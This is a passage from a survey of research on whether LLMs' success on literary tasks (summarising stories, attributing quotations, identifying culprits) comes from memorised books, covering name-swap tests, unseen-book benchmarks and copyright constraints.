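| GPT-4 | 56% | 44% | 60% | 1.76% | 5.7 words |
| Claude 2.1 | 39% | 30% | 59% | 1.25% | 4.2 words |
| Llama 2 70B | 12% | 8% | 32% | 0.96% | 4.4 words |

Recall cannot explain the good summaries, some of which impressed the writers. One said a summary was like something from SparkNotes, although no study guide to the story existed. But fewer than half of GPT-4's summaries were fully faithful, so a model can misunderstand even a short text that is new to it. All three models' summaries scored lower when the story had an unreliable narrator. In one story, the narrator claims to want a small, normal life and describes a woman who loves travelling as just like him. GPT-4 reported that she shared his desire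 for a simple life.

Unfamiliar text alone evidently does not cause copying or repetition, as both were rare. Copying was about as rare as in MovieSum's human-written summaries, though some writers objected that the models' summaries reused their distinctive phrases without quotation marks. The writers marked only seven cases of repetition, none of them in Llama's summaries, although the much smaller LLaMA 2 7B had repeated itself heavily when summarising whole books.

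The ratings for GPT-4 and Claude were no lower for longer stories. This is weak evidence about novels, which are more than ten times as long.

### Who is speaking in a novel

Michel, Epure and colleagues (2025) studied how much memorisation helps Llama 3 8B decide which character speaks each line (*Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*). They tested it on 28 novels from the 19th and 20th centuries and on *Dark Corners*, a novel published after the model's training data ended. Llama was right 90.6% of the time on 22 of the older novels, 88.5% on the other six and 97.9% on the new one.

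Llama's score therefore did not fall on a book it could not have memorised, but the new novel was also much easier. BookNLP+, an older program built for this task, scored 78.5% on the 22 novels and 98.5% on *Dark Corners*. With BookNLP+ as the control, the formula above gives −7.3 − (−20.0), or 12.7 points, which would suggest that memory accounted for Llama's whole lead on the older books. That figure is also unreliable, because both scores on the new novel were so close to 100% that Llama had no room to keep its lead.

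Michel and colleagues' second test is more informative. They took passages from each novel and replaced the speaker's name. In passages from *Persuasion*, for example, Anne Elliot became Emma. They gave Llama the title, the author and the altered passage, and asked who spoke a particular line. Llama would have to get the answer "Anne" from its training, but would get "Emma" from the passage.

For *Pride and Prejudice*, Llama gave the original name in 23% of cases and the new one in 59%. For *Dark Corners*, the figures were 0% and 84%. The prompt included a statement that the model had seen the book in training, which may have made it more likely to answer from memory.

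Llama was not noticeably more accurate overall on the novels whose original names it recalled more often (the correlation was 0.09). On lines where the narrator names the speaker, it was somewhat more accurate on those novels (the correlation was 0.34). Memory thus affected some answers, but Michel and colleagues reasonably conclude that it was not the main reason for Llama's success.

### Books with altered names or events

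In an altered-text test, a researcher changes the names or events in a famous work and leaves the rest alone, which avoids comparing two different sets of books. Suppose an edited *Pride and Prejudice* ends with Elizabeth refusing Mr Darcy for the second time. If a model's summary of this version ends with their wedding, the wedding must have come from training. Changing events is laborious because every later mention has to agree with the change, so most researchers change only the names.

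Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 on 200 passages from 40 works (television scripts, film scripts and novels). They first asked the models which work each passage came from. They then replaced the characters' names with labels such as "P0", with other English names, or with names from another culture, so that Sheldon and Amy became Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang. The works were hardest for the models to recognise when the names came from another culture.

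They used such names to test the models on six tasks. For three of these, the table shows the score with the original names, then the score with the new ones.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing who speaks in television dialogue (accuracy) | 78.2 / 32.0 | 61.4 / 31.9 | 60.8 / 29.7 |
| Summarising television episodes (ROUGE) | 37.5 / 28.7 | 40.1 / 25.9 | 35.6 / 19.3 |
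| Judging characters' personalities in novels (accuracy) | 56.0 / 52.0 | 62.0 / 46.0 | 44.0 / 40.0 |

The drops were largest when models had to guess who was speaking. Jiang and Ferraro also tested three people, two of whom did not know the series, and their accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points when the names changed. The renamed items were therefore still solvable, and the models had depended on recognising the characters. Jiang and Ferraro call this verbatim memorisation, but a model that knows how Sheldon usually talks could identify his lines without having memorised any of them.

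The drop in ROUGE scores is harder to interpret, because scores would fall automatically if the reference summaries kept the original names. Suppose a summary and its reference have 100 words each and share 38, ten of which are names, giving a ROUGE-1 score of 38. If only the summary's names change, the score drops to 28, although the summary is just as good. This could explain all of GPT-4o's loss of 8.8 points, but probably not all of DeepSeek V3's loss of 16.3. Counting how often the original names reappear in the summaries would test recall more clearly.

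Changing names made much less difference in a test on detective stories. In *WHODUNIT*, Gupta (2025) gave models public-domain mysteries and asked them to name the culprit. GPT-4o was right in 82.7% of cases overall. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark paper, puts the loss from substituted names at only about 1% to 3%. The effect of famous names is unclear. Gupta's abstract reports that widely known names lowered accuracy most, but the results section reports higher accuracy with names from *Harry Potter* or Hollywood than with an ordinary swap.

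A small loss may mean that the models followed the story, or that they recognised it despite the new names. Karpinska and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo could identify renamed novels from excerpts and work out which names had changed. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) adds that naming the culprit does not show which clues a model used, and proposes that models also pick out the sentences that serve as evidence.

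Recent models seem to follow altered facts in their input fairly well, at least when the input is short. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compares texts that models wrote from true and from altered data. On a five-point scale, the texts based on altered data scored only 0.05 points lower with Kimi K3 as the judge, but the gap was three to four times as large with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. The data covered local Czech and Slovak facts, chosen because models were less likely to know them, so an altered version of a famous novel could conflict more strongly with what a model has memorised.

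### Keeping a test book unknown

New books are unfamiliar to models only for a short time. Of the books in NoCha, 33 came out in 2023, early enough that some of the models tested in mid-2024 may have been trained on reviews or extracts. Models trained since then may have learned about all the books. Karpinska and colleagues keep adding new books for this reason, but each addition changes the test, which makes scores from different years harder to compare.

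A model's training data can include some of a sequel's background before the sequel is published. NoCha includes Colm Tóibín's *Long Island*, which continues the story of his novel *Brooklyn*. Training data that covers *Brooklyn* would give a model the main character's history, but not the new plot.

It is also hard to verify that a model does not know a book. Researchers can try to extract the book's text from the model, and The Decoder reports that such attempts failed on four commercial models with a novel published after their training. A failed extraction does not rule out that a model remembers the plot. A low score when the model is given only the title isn't proof either. Karpinska and colleagues point out that a model with partial memory of a book may fail without the text and still benefit from that memory when it has the text.

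Differences in difficulty are a problem whenever the known and unknown texts are different works. *MemoReason* (2026) deals with this by building real and invented documents from the same templates, so that only the facts differ. That would be much harder with a novel, because its style and order of events may reveal the source even when the facts are changed.

Copyright makes these tests hard to repeat. Kim and colleagues published their summaries and annotations but not the books. Karpinska and colleagues withheld their claims about copyrighted books, partly to keep those claims out of training data. They planned to release a sample based on classics, which are the books most likely to be in that data already. The two Gemini models refused to answer about 48% of the time, probably because of copyright, and only 354 of the 1,001 pairs had answers from every commercial model.

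Unpublished work avoids most of these problems, but testing a commercial model means sending the text to the company that runs it, which might then train on it. Subbiah and colleagues warned their writers of this risk and asked the companies not to train on the stories.
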